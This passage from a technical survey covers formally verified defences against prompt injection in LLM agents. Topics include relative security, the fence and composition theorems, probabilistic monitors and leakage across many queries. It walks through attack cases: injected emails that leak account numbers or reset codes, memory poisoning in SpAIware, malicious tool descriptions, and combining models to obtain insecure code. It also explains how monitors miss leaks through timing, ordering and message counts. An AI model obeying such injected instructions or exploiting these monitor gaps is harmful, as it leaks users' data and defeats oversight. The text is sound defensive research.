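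Garby and colleagues largely remove the usual gap between formal description and deployed code by writing the interpreter in Lean, which also checks their proofs. The proofs therefore cover the same interpreter that calls the language model. They also prove that running it on randomly sampled model replies gives the same distribution of results as the calculus's mathematical definition. The guarantees still depend mainly on the correctness of Lean, the labels on incoming data, and the policies.

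On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the calculus completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. These two successes do not necessarily contradict the theorem, because a policy can permit an action that the benchmark counts as an attack, even when the interpreter tracks every label correctly.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

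Noninterference rules out some agents that do what their users want. A calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests reveals the user's availability to whoever asks, so what outsiders see depends on private data. A developer can list the permitted disclosures, but each task then needs its own list.

Dongol avoids the list by comparing two agents. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes from the user's request before either agent reads anything untrusted. Both also run under the same runtime monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak. In simplified form, the condition for every pair of secrets $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

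$$\exists a:\ O_{\text{agent}}(a,s_1)\neq O_{\text{agent}}(a,s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists a':\ O_{\text{ref}}(a',s_1)\neq O_{\text{ref}}(a',s_2).$$

If an attacker can write a text $a$ that reveals which of two secrets the real agent holds, some text $a'$ must reveal the same thing through the reference agent. Three small agents from Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, illustrate this.

The summariser looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. An instruction injected in the email makes it request a web page at an address that contains the account number. The summariser fails because this request reveals the number to the attacker, while the reference agent follows the plan, which never requests a web page, and reveals nothing. If the monitor withdraws the web tool when the summariser reads the email, the summariser cannot make the injected request and passes.

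The meeting-reply agent sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection makes it send the calendar in response to an email that is not a meeting request. The agent passes because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by asking for a meeting. Dongol's verdict applies only to this injection, and a different one might leak something else.

In the reset-code example, the same agent also has access to a private password-reset code, and an injection makes it include the code in its reply. The agent fails because no email can make the reference agent reveal the code.

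Relative security can let an attacker learn far more than an honest user would. Suppose an agent tells people whether a four-digit number they submit matches a secret PIN. An honest user's guess tests only one of the 10,000 possible PINs. An injection that sends the attacker the whole PIN is still "relatively secure", because for any two PINs, the reference agent would answer some guess differently. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this leak by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowledge of the secret.

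A further theorem shows that if the reference agent discloses at most some stated information, such as the calendar, then so does a relatively secure agent. An auditor can therefore examine what the plan reveals without attacks, and the same limit holds when the agent is under attack.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that it makes every plan relatively secure under the following conditions:

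1. A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter carries it out.
2. At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction can call.
3. No later trusted input gives any of these tools back.
4. Each injected instruction makes a single tool call.
5. The model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. The contents of the injected calls may depend on the secrets.
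6. The attacker sees the contents and order of the permitted calls, but not their timing, and does not see refused calls.
7. The run ends. For a run that may never end, the model must not keep obeying injected instructions for ever without returning to the plan.

Within these limits, the theorem holds whatever the attacker writes and however the model interprets it. The monitor silently blocks every injected call, so these calls change nothing the attacker can see. Every other step matches a step of the reference agent. The proof treats the agent and the monitor separately, and it also establishes the stricter, uniform version of the theorem.

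The single-call condition matters because an injected instruction that can run a small program can overwrite the agent's stored data, putting a secret into a message that the plan was going to send anyway. The fence does not stop this, because the leaking call belongs to the plan. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for injected programs that run in a sandbox, where the system discards whatever they write. This version requires the fence to cover reads as well as calls.

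The proof checker Isabelle has checked the whole development, about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, but this should be little cause for concern because Isabelle verifies every step regardless of how it was produced.

### Why usefulness needs its own check

A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor. Neither agent can do anything, so there is no difference between their behaviour.

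A defence can also block legitimate work in less obvious ways. Dongol proves that an agent with CaMeL-style labels is secure however its quarantined model behaves, but only because the monitor refuses every reply from that model, including the honest one the user wanted. In another example, a fence stops an attack on a coding agent by removing the agent's ability to propose changes to a public repository. If the user had asked the agent to fix a problem in that repository, the fence would have blocked the fix too.

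A developer should therefore run the monitored agent on ordinary tasks, without an attack, and report how many it completes. The table for FIDES includes this figure. Without it, readers can tell little from a security proof about whether anyone could use the agent.

User approval can restore some of the lost usefulness, but its security depends on what the user approves. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call may use up the approval first and send something else. If the user approves the exact text, the only email that can go out is the one the user has read. Dongol proves that approving the exact text is secure against injected calls to the email tool, provided that the attacker cannot see timing. An attacker who can see timing may notice that a reply arrived one step early. This happens only if the injected message was identical to the approved one, so the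 attacker can learn whether the secret equals the reply. Frequent approval requests also tire people, as Costa and colleagues note, and tired users approve things they shouldn't.

### What the proofs leave out

These methods limit actions and the flow of data, which is less than most people mean by a safe agent. Some of the gaps in one proof can be filled by another:

| What relative security leaves out | Example | Whether another method here helps |
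|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | The summary is false, and the manager believes it | Only by refusing all untrusted text |
| Unwanted actions that leak nothing | An injection makes the agent delete a file | FIDES can refuse consequential calls that untrusted text influenced |
| Timing | A reply arrives early when a guess is right | PlanTERS has a separate analysis that covers timing for some agents |
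| Agents without a fixed plan | The model chooses each step after reading the last result | FIDES and the LLMbda calculus both cover such agents |
| Tools that bypass the monitor | The agent uses a browser that the monitor does not control | No |

Dongol also excludes tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The search query may contain private data, and the attacker can choose the answer after seeing the query. The fence theorem is therefore not enough for an agent that searches the web during a task.

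An attacker can also learn secrets by counting messages. Dongol describes a monitor that allows requests only to one newsletter's web address. An injection could make the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The attacker can then learn about the secret from whether the newsletter request arrives, even though the request doesn't contain it. The analysis without timing misses this leak because it compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages.

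### An adaptive test of a monitor

An attacker can't get around a valid proof by rephrasing a prompt, but may find a mistake in the policy or the code. Most published results for these systems come from fixed benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that similar results looked convincing for the twelve defences that adaptive attacks later broke.

Progent is a monitor that checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs. An adaptive attack, written with knowledge of the defence, was no more successful, at 2.6%.

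This is mildly encouraging, though the test covered one monitor, one weak model and one hand-written type of attack. Narisetty and colleagues leave stronger automated attacks for later work and do not claim that such monitors are robust in general. If Progent's code worked as intended, the attacks that still succeeded used calls that its rules allowed, so better rules might stop them. Progent can also have a language model write the rules, which gives an attacker another target besides the monitor.

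### When the labels are uncertain

So far, each label has been a fact, such as "this file is secret". In practice, a label may come from a detector that is sometimes wrong. A monitor can treat every score above 50% as a yes, but it then discards any risk below that. If one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another has a 25% chance, the monitor passes both, even though the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

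Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk consistent with them. In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, sensitive data survives in A with probability $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, and the chance of a leak is

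$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09\times0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the events may be related. The tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, and file B might be sensitive only when nothing survives in file A. The worst case is then

$$\min(0.9,\,0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.$$

A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow this one under the independence assumption but block it under the worst-case calculation. The difference can be much larger, as when the same removal tool is run twice. Assuming independence, the second run cuts a 10% failure rate to 1%, but if the tool misses the same items both times, the rate is still 10%.

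An exact calculation has to consider every combination of facts, and 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that the resulting risk estimate is never below the true worst case, but it can be too high, so the defence may block harmless actions.

The failure rates come from tests on labelled examples. If a test has no failures, the recommended upper limit comes from the formula in the third section, so 300 trials without a failure give a limit of about 1%. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence these rates. That is reasonable for a detector that reads only files written by colleagues, but not if an attacker can keep rewriting a file until the detector misses it. Certifying the detector with a method from one of the earlier sections might justify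 the assumption for a limited set of changes.

### Checking a deployed system

A proof about a monitor applies to a real agent only if the software around it matches the proof's assumptions. Dongol lists seven, which the table pairs with signs that an auditor could look for:

| Assumption | What has to be true | How a failure might show |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | The interpreter carries out the plan, and the model cannot alter it | A planned email goes to a different address |
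| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read passes through the monitor | An outside server records a request that is missing from the monitor's log |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | An outside tool's description is in the model's context before any logged read |
| Silent denials | Outsiders cannot tell that the monitor refused a call | A refusal appears in an error message or a public log |
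| Limited observation | Outsiders cannot see the agent's internal steps | Showing the user an answer loads an image from an outside server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The agent acts on text from an earlier conversation |
| Trusted channels | Outsiders cannot write to trusted sources | A stranger's invitation appears in a "trusted" calendar |

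Dongol's model of SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that a researcher reported in 2024, shows how starting a fresh session can fail to protect the user. In the attack, an instruction from a web page entered ChatGPT's long-term memory and made later conversations send the user's messages to an outside server. In Dongol's model, the monitor removes the image-loading tool when the agent reads a web page but treats the memory as part of a clean session. Each new session therefore starts with the attacker's text in the agent's context and the tool still available. The theorem applies again once the monitor treats the memory as untrusted text.

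The labels need checking too. Narisetty and colleagues warn that users can paste hostile text into their own requests, which most systems trust completely. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. An auditor should ask for unlabelled data to be treated as untrusted by default.

An auditor can also test for leaks directly by running the agent twice with the same hostile text but different private data, and comparing what outsiders receive. The auditor should replace the model with a simple program that always makes the injected call, because a real model may happen to ignore the hostile text. If outsiders can tell the two runs apart, and no input to the reference agent would reveal the same difference, the agent has a leak. Passing this test for a few pairs of secrets does not prove that the agent is secure.

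| Part | FIDES | Fence theorem | Probabilistic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | No forbidden call runs, and no secret flows directly to someone who may not read it | Outsiders can learn no distinction between secrets that the reference agent could not also reveal | The risk of breaking the policy stays within a chosen limit |
| Threat set | Any text from sources with an untrusted label | Any untrusted text, if each injected instruction makes one call on a withdrawn tool | Any text or tool call that leaves the tools' failure rates unchanged |
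| Attacker's knowledge | The whole design, including the policy | The whole design, but not timing or refused calls | The tools, the policy and the failure rates |
| Strength | Certain | Certain | A probability no higher than the calculated limit, if the estimated rates are right |
| Trusted parts | The labels, the policy, the checking code, the user's messages and the tool descriptions | The planner, the interpreter, the monitor and the seven assumptions above | The monitor, the policy, the rules for each tool and the measured failure rates |

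## Combining defences without losing the guarantee

A deployed agent usually has several defences. The office worker's agent might have a filter with a certified radius, a detector with a measured miss rate and a monitor that withdraws tools after the agent reads untrusted data. Even if each defence has a sound guarantee, the agent as a whole may have none.

A property is composable if any system built from parts that have the property also has it, without a new proof for the whole system. "Every email goes to a listed address" is composable, because if every component that can send email obeys the rule, so does the system. Most of the guarantees in the earlier sections do not compose as easily. Natanzi and Tang observe that defences against single weaknesses rarely compose, and they list composable defences against prompt injection as an open problem.

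### Adding up failure probabilities

Suppose one defence fails with probability at most 0.02 and another with probability at most 0.03. If either defence can stop an attack alone, the attack gets through only when both fail. If the system is safe only when both work, one failure is enough. For failure probabilities of at most $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$,

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] \le \min(\delta_1,\delta_2), \qquad \Pr[\text{at least one fails}] \le \delta_1+\delta_2.$$

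| What the system needs | Worst case | If the failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Either defence works | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Both defences work | 0.05 | 0.0494 |

Suppose one defence misses 20 of 1,000 equally likely attacks and the other misses 30. If either defence is enough to stop an attack, the worst case is that the 20 are all among the 30, so the combination fails on 20 attacks. If both defences must work, the worst case is that the two groups don't overlap, so the combination fails on 50. Assuming independence barely changes the bound when both must work, but lowers it by a factor of 33 when either is enough. A developer who multiplies the probabilities without justifying independence may therefore greatly overstate the protection.

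A system can combine the same two filters under either rule. If it blocks a prompt whenever either filter flags it, one working filter is enough to catch an attack, but the filters' false refusal rates add. In the two-stage design by Cunningham and colleagues, the heavier stage examines only what the first stage escalates, so both stages must flag an attack to catch it. Their miss rates therefore add, while the false refusal rate is at most the lower of the two stages' rates.

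Developers can sometimes design two defences to fail independently. If each defence draws its own random numbers after the attacker has committed to an input, the two failures are independent for that input. If both bounds also hold for every input in the threat set, 0.0006 is a proved bound on the chance that both defences fail. Two voting defences with separate random masks could meet these conditions, but two trained classifiers usually can't, because a prompt that one misses may well be hard for the other. Only measurement can show how often this happens.

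Both bounds must also apply to the same inputs. If the 0.02 bound covers prompts with up to six replaced tokens and the 0.03 bound covers prompts with up to 20 tokens added at the end, a prompt with both kinds of change lies outside both threat sets and has no guarantee. Similarly, an average miss rate of 2% on one collection of attacks cannot be combined with an average of 3% on another, because neither figure applies to the other collection.

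In the worst case, the second defence does not improve on the 0.02 bound that the better defence guarantees alone. It can still be worth having, because if the proof of the 0.02 bound relied on code with a bug, the 0.03 bound still holds, provided that its own proof did not rely on the same code.

### How one defence can void another's certificate

The arithmetic assumes that each defence still works as its proof describes when the two are combined. A rewriter in front of a filter can break this assumption because it changes the filter's input.

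Take a filter that provably flags a harmful request after up to six edits. In front of it, the developer puts a rewriter that expands abbreviations, so that one edit to the prompt can cause up to four edits in the rewritten text. One edit by the attacker becomes at most four, which is within the filter's radius. Two edits can become eight, which is outside it. The combined system therefore has a certified radius of one. In general, if the filter's radius is $R$ and the rewriter turns each edit into at most $L$, the combined radius is

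$$\left\lfloor \frac{R}{L} \right\rfloor.$$

The developer must also count the six edits from the rewritten request, and should therefore calculate the filter's certificate on the rewriter's output. Even without an attack, the rewriter might turn a request that the filter flags into one that it passes.

If nobody can bound $L$, the combination has no certificate. This is usually the case when a language model does the rewriting, because changing one word in the prompt could change the whole paraphrase. The combination may still stop more known attacks than the filter alone, but the filter's radius no longer applies to what the attacker types.

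Putting the filter first preserves its certificate, because the filter then reads the attacker's text directly. But the protected model receives the rewritten text, which the filter has not checked. To guarantee that the model never receives text the filter would flag, the developer has to put the filter last.

If a second filter reads the same text as the first and can only block prompts, adding it cannot void a certificate that the first filter blocks an attack. It can void a guarantee that harmless requests get through.

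### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The abbreviation rewriter kept some of the certificate because its guarantee, at most four edits for each one, supplied what the filter's proof needed to assume. Assume-guarantee reasoning turns this into a general method. For each part, the developer proves a conditional statement: if the input meets an assumption, the output meets a guarantee. With $\langle A\rangle\, M\, \langle B\rangle$ as shorthand for "if the input of $M$ meets $A$, its output meets $B$", the basic rule is

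$$\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle B\rangle \ \text{ and }\ \langle B\rangle\, M_2\, \langle C\rangle \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle A\rangle\, M_1 \text{ then } M_2\, \langle C\rangle.$$

The developer can later replace $M_1$ with any other part that has the same guarantee, without changing the proof about $M_2$. The method dates back to at least 1983. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026), which analyses how capabilities combine, cites work on it from that year by the computer scientist Cliff Jones.

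Dongol analyses a defence that fits this rule, in which a trusted sanitiser rewrites untrusted text before the model reads it. If the model never treats the sanitiser's output as an instruction, the agent takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent, whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is then relatively secure with any plan and any monitor. The guarantee depends on the model as well as the sanitiser, because no sanitiser would work with a model that treated every text as an instruction. The assumption that the model won't treat the output as an instruction is plausible if the sanitiser passes on only a number or a date. If it passes on free text, the developer would have to rely on how the model was trained.

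Components can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose component A provably sends a secret only if B has already sent one, and B only if A has. Neither can send the first secret, so no secret is ever sent. But if each replies only after the other has, both may wait for ever. Circular arguments of this kind can prove that something forbidden never happens, because we can check them step by step from the start, but they cannot in general prove that something useful eventually happens.

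### The PlanTERS composition theorem

The fence theorem in the last section is one case of a broader theorem in Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, which divides the proof between the agent and its monitor. The theorem uses three terms:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the class of requests that the monitor must refuse after an untrusted read, such as every call to the email tool.
- The agent is tainted while its model's context contains untrusted text.
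- The monitor is in deny mode while it refuses every request in $\mathcal{D}$.

A developer has to prove the following about the agent:

1. Apart from extra requests in $\mathcal{D}$, the agent follows the same plan as the reference agent.
2. It makes these extra requests only while tainted, and after a refusal it continues as though it had never made the request.
3. It starts untainted, becomes tainted only through an untrusted read that the monitor allowed, and stays tainted until a fresh session clears the context.

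The proof about the monitor has to show that:

1. The monitor enters deny mode at every untrusted read it allows.
2. It stays in deny mode until a fresh session, whatever requests it receives.
3. In deny mode, it refuses every request in $\mathcal{D}$ without changing its own state.

One condition links the two proofs, and it must hold at every step:

$$\text{the agent is tainted} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the monitor is in deny mode}.$$

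The obligations are enough to establish this link. The agent starts untainted, so the condition holds at first. An untrusted read turns on both the taint and deny mode, and both last until a fresh session, which removes the taint. Every extra request is therefore silently refused. The reference agent waits while this happens, and every other step of the real agent matches a step of the reference agent. Outsiders see the same messages in the same order from both agents, though not necessarily at the same times.

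A refusal must not change the monitor's state, because the change could affect which later actions the monitor allows. For example, if a monitor locks every tool after three refusals, three injected requests could trigger the lock. The monitor would then block a planned email that the reference agent would have sent. Outsiders could notice the missing email, even though the monitor refused every injected request.

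Splitting the proof saves work because the monitor's half does not depend on the plan. A company with 20 agents and five monitors would need 25 proofs instead of 100, provided they all use the same class $\mathcal{D}$ and the same definition of taint.

### Why order and timing matter

A monitor can be correct and still enter deny mode too late. Dongol compares three agents that each read an untrusted email and a secret. Each agent's plan also contains a lock, a step that makes the monitor withdraw the sending tool for the rest of the run.

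| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected call can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Email, secret, lock | The secret, just before the lock |
| Middle fence | Email, lock, secret | Data already in the agent's memory, just before the lock |
| Early fence | Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

The middle fence is the easiest to get wrong, because the agent may remember private data from earlier work. A developer who thinks only about the secret in the plan would miss this, since the lock comes before the agent reads that secret. With either the middle or the late fence, the agent is briefly tainted while the monitor still allows sending, so the link between taint and deny mode fails. The early fence is secure against every attack in which each injected instruction makes a single call.

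Restoring a tool too soon causes the same failure. Each day, one of Dongol's agents reads a confidential report, posts it to the user's private workspace, reads an outside email and shows that email to the user. The monitor withdraws the sending tool when the email arrives and restores it with the next report. On the second day, the first day's email is still in the model's context when the tool is restored, so an instruction in that email can make the model send the new report to the attacker.

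The fix is to start each day with a fresh session that clears the context, and to restore the tool only then. That way, deny mode lasts as long as the taint does. The fence theorem's extra condition for endless runs also applies, because the loop never ends.

Whether a limit on the number of calls is secure also depends on order. Suppose a monitor allows one email per run. If the agent sends the planned email before it reads anything untrusted, the monitor blocks every injected email. If the agent reads untrusted content first, an injected call can email out a secret, and the monitor then blocks the planned email. The composition theorem doesn't cover this monitor, which has no deny mode, but Dongol proves the safe order secure by a different method. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

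The fence must also cover tools from every supplier. In another of Dongol's cases, the agent uses tools from two servers, one trusted and one malicious. A tool description on the malicious server contains an instruction to misuse a tool on the trusted server. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools does not prevent the leak.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

The composition theorem covers combining an agent with a monitor, but relative security is not composable in general, as Dongol states. For example, the summariser from the last section is secure with either the inbox or the web tool alone, but it leaks with both, because an instruction can arrive through the inbox and the web tool can send the secret out.

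Spera describes such combinations with rules of the form "these capabilities together produce that one". For the summariser, one rule would be

$$\{\text{read outside email},\ \text{fetch web pages}\} \rightarrow \{\text{leak}\}.$$

A program starts with the combined capabilities of all the agents and applies the rules until nothing new appears. If one agent can only read email and another can only fetch pages, neither can cause the leak alone, but together they can. A check that looks only for individually dangerous capabilities misses this, because the leak requires both. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents proved safe separately can be unsafe as a group.

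Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool use included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous. Spera's calculation is fast, but it can find a leak only if somebody has written a rule for it. Spera concedes that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera's employer sells AI systems, and Spera has a provisional patent on the method.

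Removing a tool can also make an agent fail a relative-security analysis. Suppose the plan emails a confidential report to an outsider by design, and an injection makes the agent send the same report to the same outsider through the web tool. The agent is relatively secure, because the reference agent discloses the report anyway. If the monitor withdraws the email tool, the reference agent discloses nothing, but the injection still works through the web tool. The agent now fails, even though the outsider learns no more than before. An auditor therefore has to repeat the analysis even after tightening permissions.

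### Noninterference and universal composability

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) found that two systems can each satisfy noninterference while their combination does not.

A small example shows how this can happen. Component A holds a secret bit $s$. It draws a random bit $a$, sends it privately to component B, and receives a random bit $b$ from B in return. A then publishes $s\oplus a\oplus b$, and B publishes $a\oplus b$, where $\oplus$ means adding bits and keeping only whether the total is odd. A's published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $s$ and $b$ are, because $a$ is random. B's published bit is equally random whatever $a$ is. But anyone who sees both can calculate

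$$(s\oplus a\oplus b)\oplus(a\oplus b) = s.$$

The leak requires private messages in both directions. If B never sent $b$ to A, the published bits would be $s\oplus a$ and $a\oplus b$. Adding them gives $s\oplus b$, which is still random. This fits *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995), which proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback. The paper also gave a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference. Agents usually have plenty of feedback, since each tool call can affect what the model reads next.

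Another solution is to require a stronger property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness, a property that limits what users can infer about sensitive information and still holds when restrictive systems are connected.

Ordinary assume-guarantee rules are not enough for noninterference, because checking it means comparing runs with different secrets. A rule about email addresses can be checked on a single run. *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* places information-flow properties like noninterference outside the class covered by a well-known composition principle of Abadi and Lamport, and develops a separate theory for them. The LLMbda calculus from the last section avoids part of the problem, because its theorem already covers any program made by joining two others.

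Cryptography has a more demanding standard, universal composability, which Ran Canetti published in 2001. Cryptographers first define an ideal service that always does its job correctly, such as a trusted courier who never reveals a message. A real protocol meets the standard if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal service such that no outside program can tell the two apart. This outside program, called the environment, chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and can communicate with the attacker throughout, so it can stand for any other software running at the same time.

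Canetti proved that any larger system designed around the ideal service remains as secure when it uses the real protocol instead. The standard is hard to meet. In the same year, Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that two parties cannot achieve even some basic tasks, such as committing to a hidden value, without extra help like a random string that both trust.

Dongol's reference agent resembles an ideal service, but relative security has no environment to represent other software and does not cover systems of several agents. To meet Canetti's standard, a defence would need an exact description of its ideal version. A developer can write one for a monitor that restricts email, but not for a filter that blocks "harmful" text.

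### Many queries and several models

A user can ask several permitted questions, possibly of different systems, and combine the answers into something a developer meant to withhold. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a defence should therefore limit what the attacker learns in total, instead of judging each answer separately.

They measure this by the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If it rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leakage is

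$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 25% to 80% is a leakage of about 1.34 bits. In tests of 2024 models on biology questions, asking separate permitted questions leaked about twice as much information as a standard automated jailbreak, and a guard model flagged them less often.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for $k$ questions. If the expected leakage from any one answer is at most $\varepsilon$, then

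$$\text{total leakage} \;\le\; k\varepsilon + \text{a term for dependence between the answers}.$$

The dependence term can be larger than $k\varepsilon$. Suppose one answer reveals a random bit $r$ and another reveals $s\oplus r$, where $s$ is the forbidden bit. Each answer alone leaks nothing about $s$, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, but together they reveal $s$, and the dependence term is one bit. This term is zero if the answers are independent given $s$, but a developer would have to establish that independence.

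Even without this term, enforcing the limit can make the model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that returns each answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns nothing. If a developer allows one bit of leakage over 100 questions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the worst single answer would leak half a bit, $t$ is $0.01/0.5$, so honest users would receive only 2% of their answers wherever the defence applies. The theorem also fixes all $k$ questions in advance, whereas the attacker in the team's experiments could use earlier answers to choose later questions. $k$ also has to count questions from every account the attacker controls.

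An attacker can also combine models from different developers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who give the difficult but permitted part of a task to a capable model and the easy but forbidden part to a weaker one. When the task was to write insecure code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

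That was the largest gain among the pairs tested. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. A language model judged the results instead of security experts, and all the models are now old. The exact rates therefore matter less than the fact that Claude never had to produce anything forbidden.

A certificate that Claude never outputs malicious code could therefore be true even if Claude contributed to the result. Assume-guarantee reasoning cannot rule this out, because the developer of one model does not control the others. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests as new models appear, which provides evidence but not a guarantee.

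| Part | Two defences, either of which suffices | PlanTERS composition theorem | Limit on leakage over $k$ questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | At least one defence stops the attack | Outsiders can learn no distinction between secrets that the reference agent could not also reveal | The attacker's expected gain in confidence stays within a limit |
| Threat set | Inputs that both bounds cover | Any untrusted text, if the extra requests it causes all belong to $\mathcal{D}$ | Any $k$ questions fixed in advance |
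| Attacker's knowledge | Only what both proofs allow | The whole design, but not timing or refused requests | The design and a stated range of prior beliefs, but not the random draws |
| Strength | A failure probability of at most 0.02, or 0.0006 with proved independence | Certain | At most $k\varepsilon$ plus the dependence term |
| Trusted parts | Those behind the 0.02 bound, or behind both bounds for 0.0006 | The planner, the interpreter, the monitor and the deployment assumptions | The random numbers, the count of questions, and the estimates of $\varepsilon$ and of dependence |

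## Measuring whether layered defences fail together

In the last section, two defences with failure rates of 2% and 3% had a joint failure rate of 0.06% if they failed independently, and up to 2% if they did not. Nobody can prove independence for most real defences, so developers have to measure their joint failure rate to know how much a second layer adds.

### The formula for joint failure

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that get past each layer alone. If both layers receive the same inputs, the share that gets past both is exactly

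$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, with each layer given a 1 for every attack it lets through and a 0 for every attack it stops. If the failures are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplication. It is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

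With failure rates of 2% and 3% and a $\rho$ of 0.3, about 0.78% of attacks get past both layers. This is 13 times the rate if the layers failed independently, but still less than half of the 2% that the better layer would let through alone. The highest possible $\rho$ for this pair is 0.81, at which every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds nothing. $\rho$ can reach 1 only if the two failure rates are equal.

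### Seven safeguards and three questions

Developers often combine layers that work in different ways, assuming they will miss different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, and again on Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The safeguards were two filters for unnatural text, a guard model, two activation probes (one early in the network and one in the middle), a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a vote over responses to altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM. The main attack was an automated search that used information about the defence it faced and could add fluent sentences to a harmful request. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard, with 100 requests per run.

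They distinguish three questions that people often treat as one:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both layers? | Attack each layer separately and compare the requests that succeed |
| Do both layers miss the same prompts? | Send identical prompts to both layers |
| What gets through the complete stack? | Attack all the layers together |

The formula for $p_{12}$ applies only when both layers are given the same prompts. An attacker might get a request past a text filter with one wording and past a guard model with another, even though neither wording gets past both. Each layer alone is then vulnerable to the request, but together they still stop it.

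When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers separately on Vicuna, the correlations between pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. As a control, they also ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no defence. The average correlation between pairs of these runs was 0.620, mainly because some requests are easier than others to get answered. The correlations between layers therefore may not be evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

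Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three control correlations ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair from the control. Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, but the guard let through so few attacks that there was little to correlate.

This does not mean that the layers fail independently, since a simpler explanation is that most of them had almost no effect. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no defence and between 72% and 75% of the time against five of the seven safeguards, so comparing two of those five is much like comparing two runs against the undefended model. Only the vote (65%) and the guard model (3%) clearly lowered the success rate.

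Sending identical prompts to every layer confirmed this. One text filter and the early probe blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. Each one's failures also had a correlation of 1 with those of the undefended model. Without that comparison, a developer might have concluded that the filter and the probe shared a blind spot, when neither was blocking anything.

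The middle probe shows how misleading an ordinary accuracy test can be. It scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one from the same benchmark 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the attack produced on Vicuna. On Llama-2 it blocked 48 of 100, but the attack had failed on 47 of those 48 requests even without a defence.

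### Attacking the whole stack

One can predict how a stack will perform by counting the requests on which separate attacks beat every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with direct attacks on the assembled stack:

| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Strongest layer alone | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
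| The two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |

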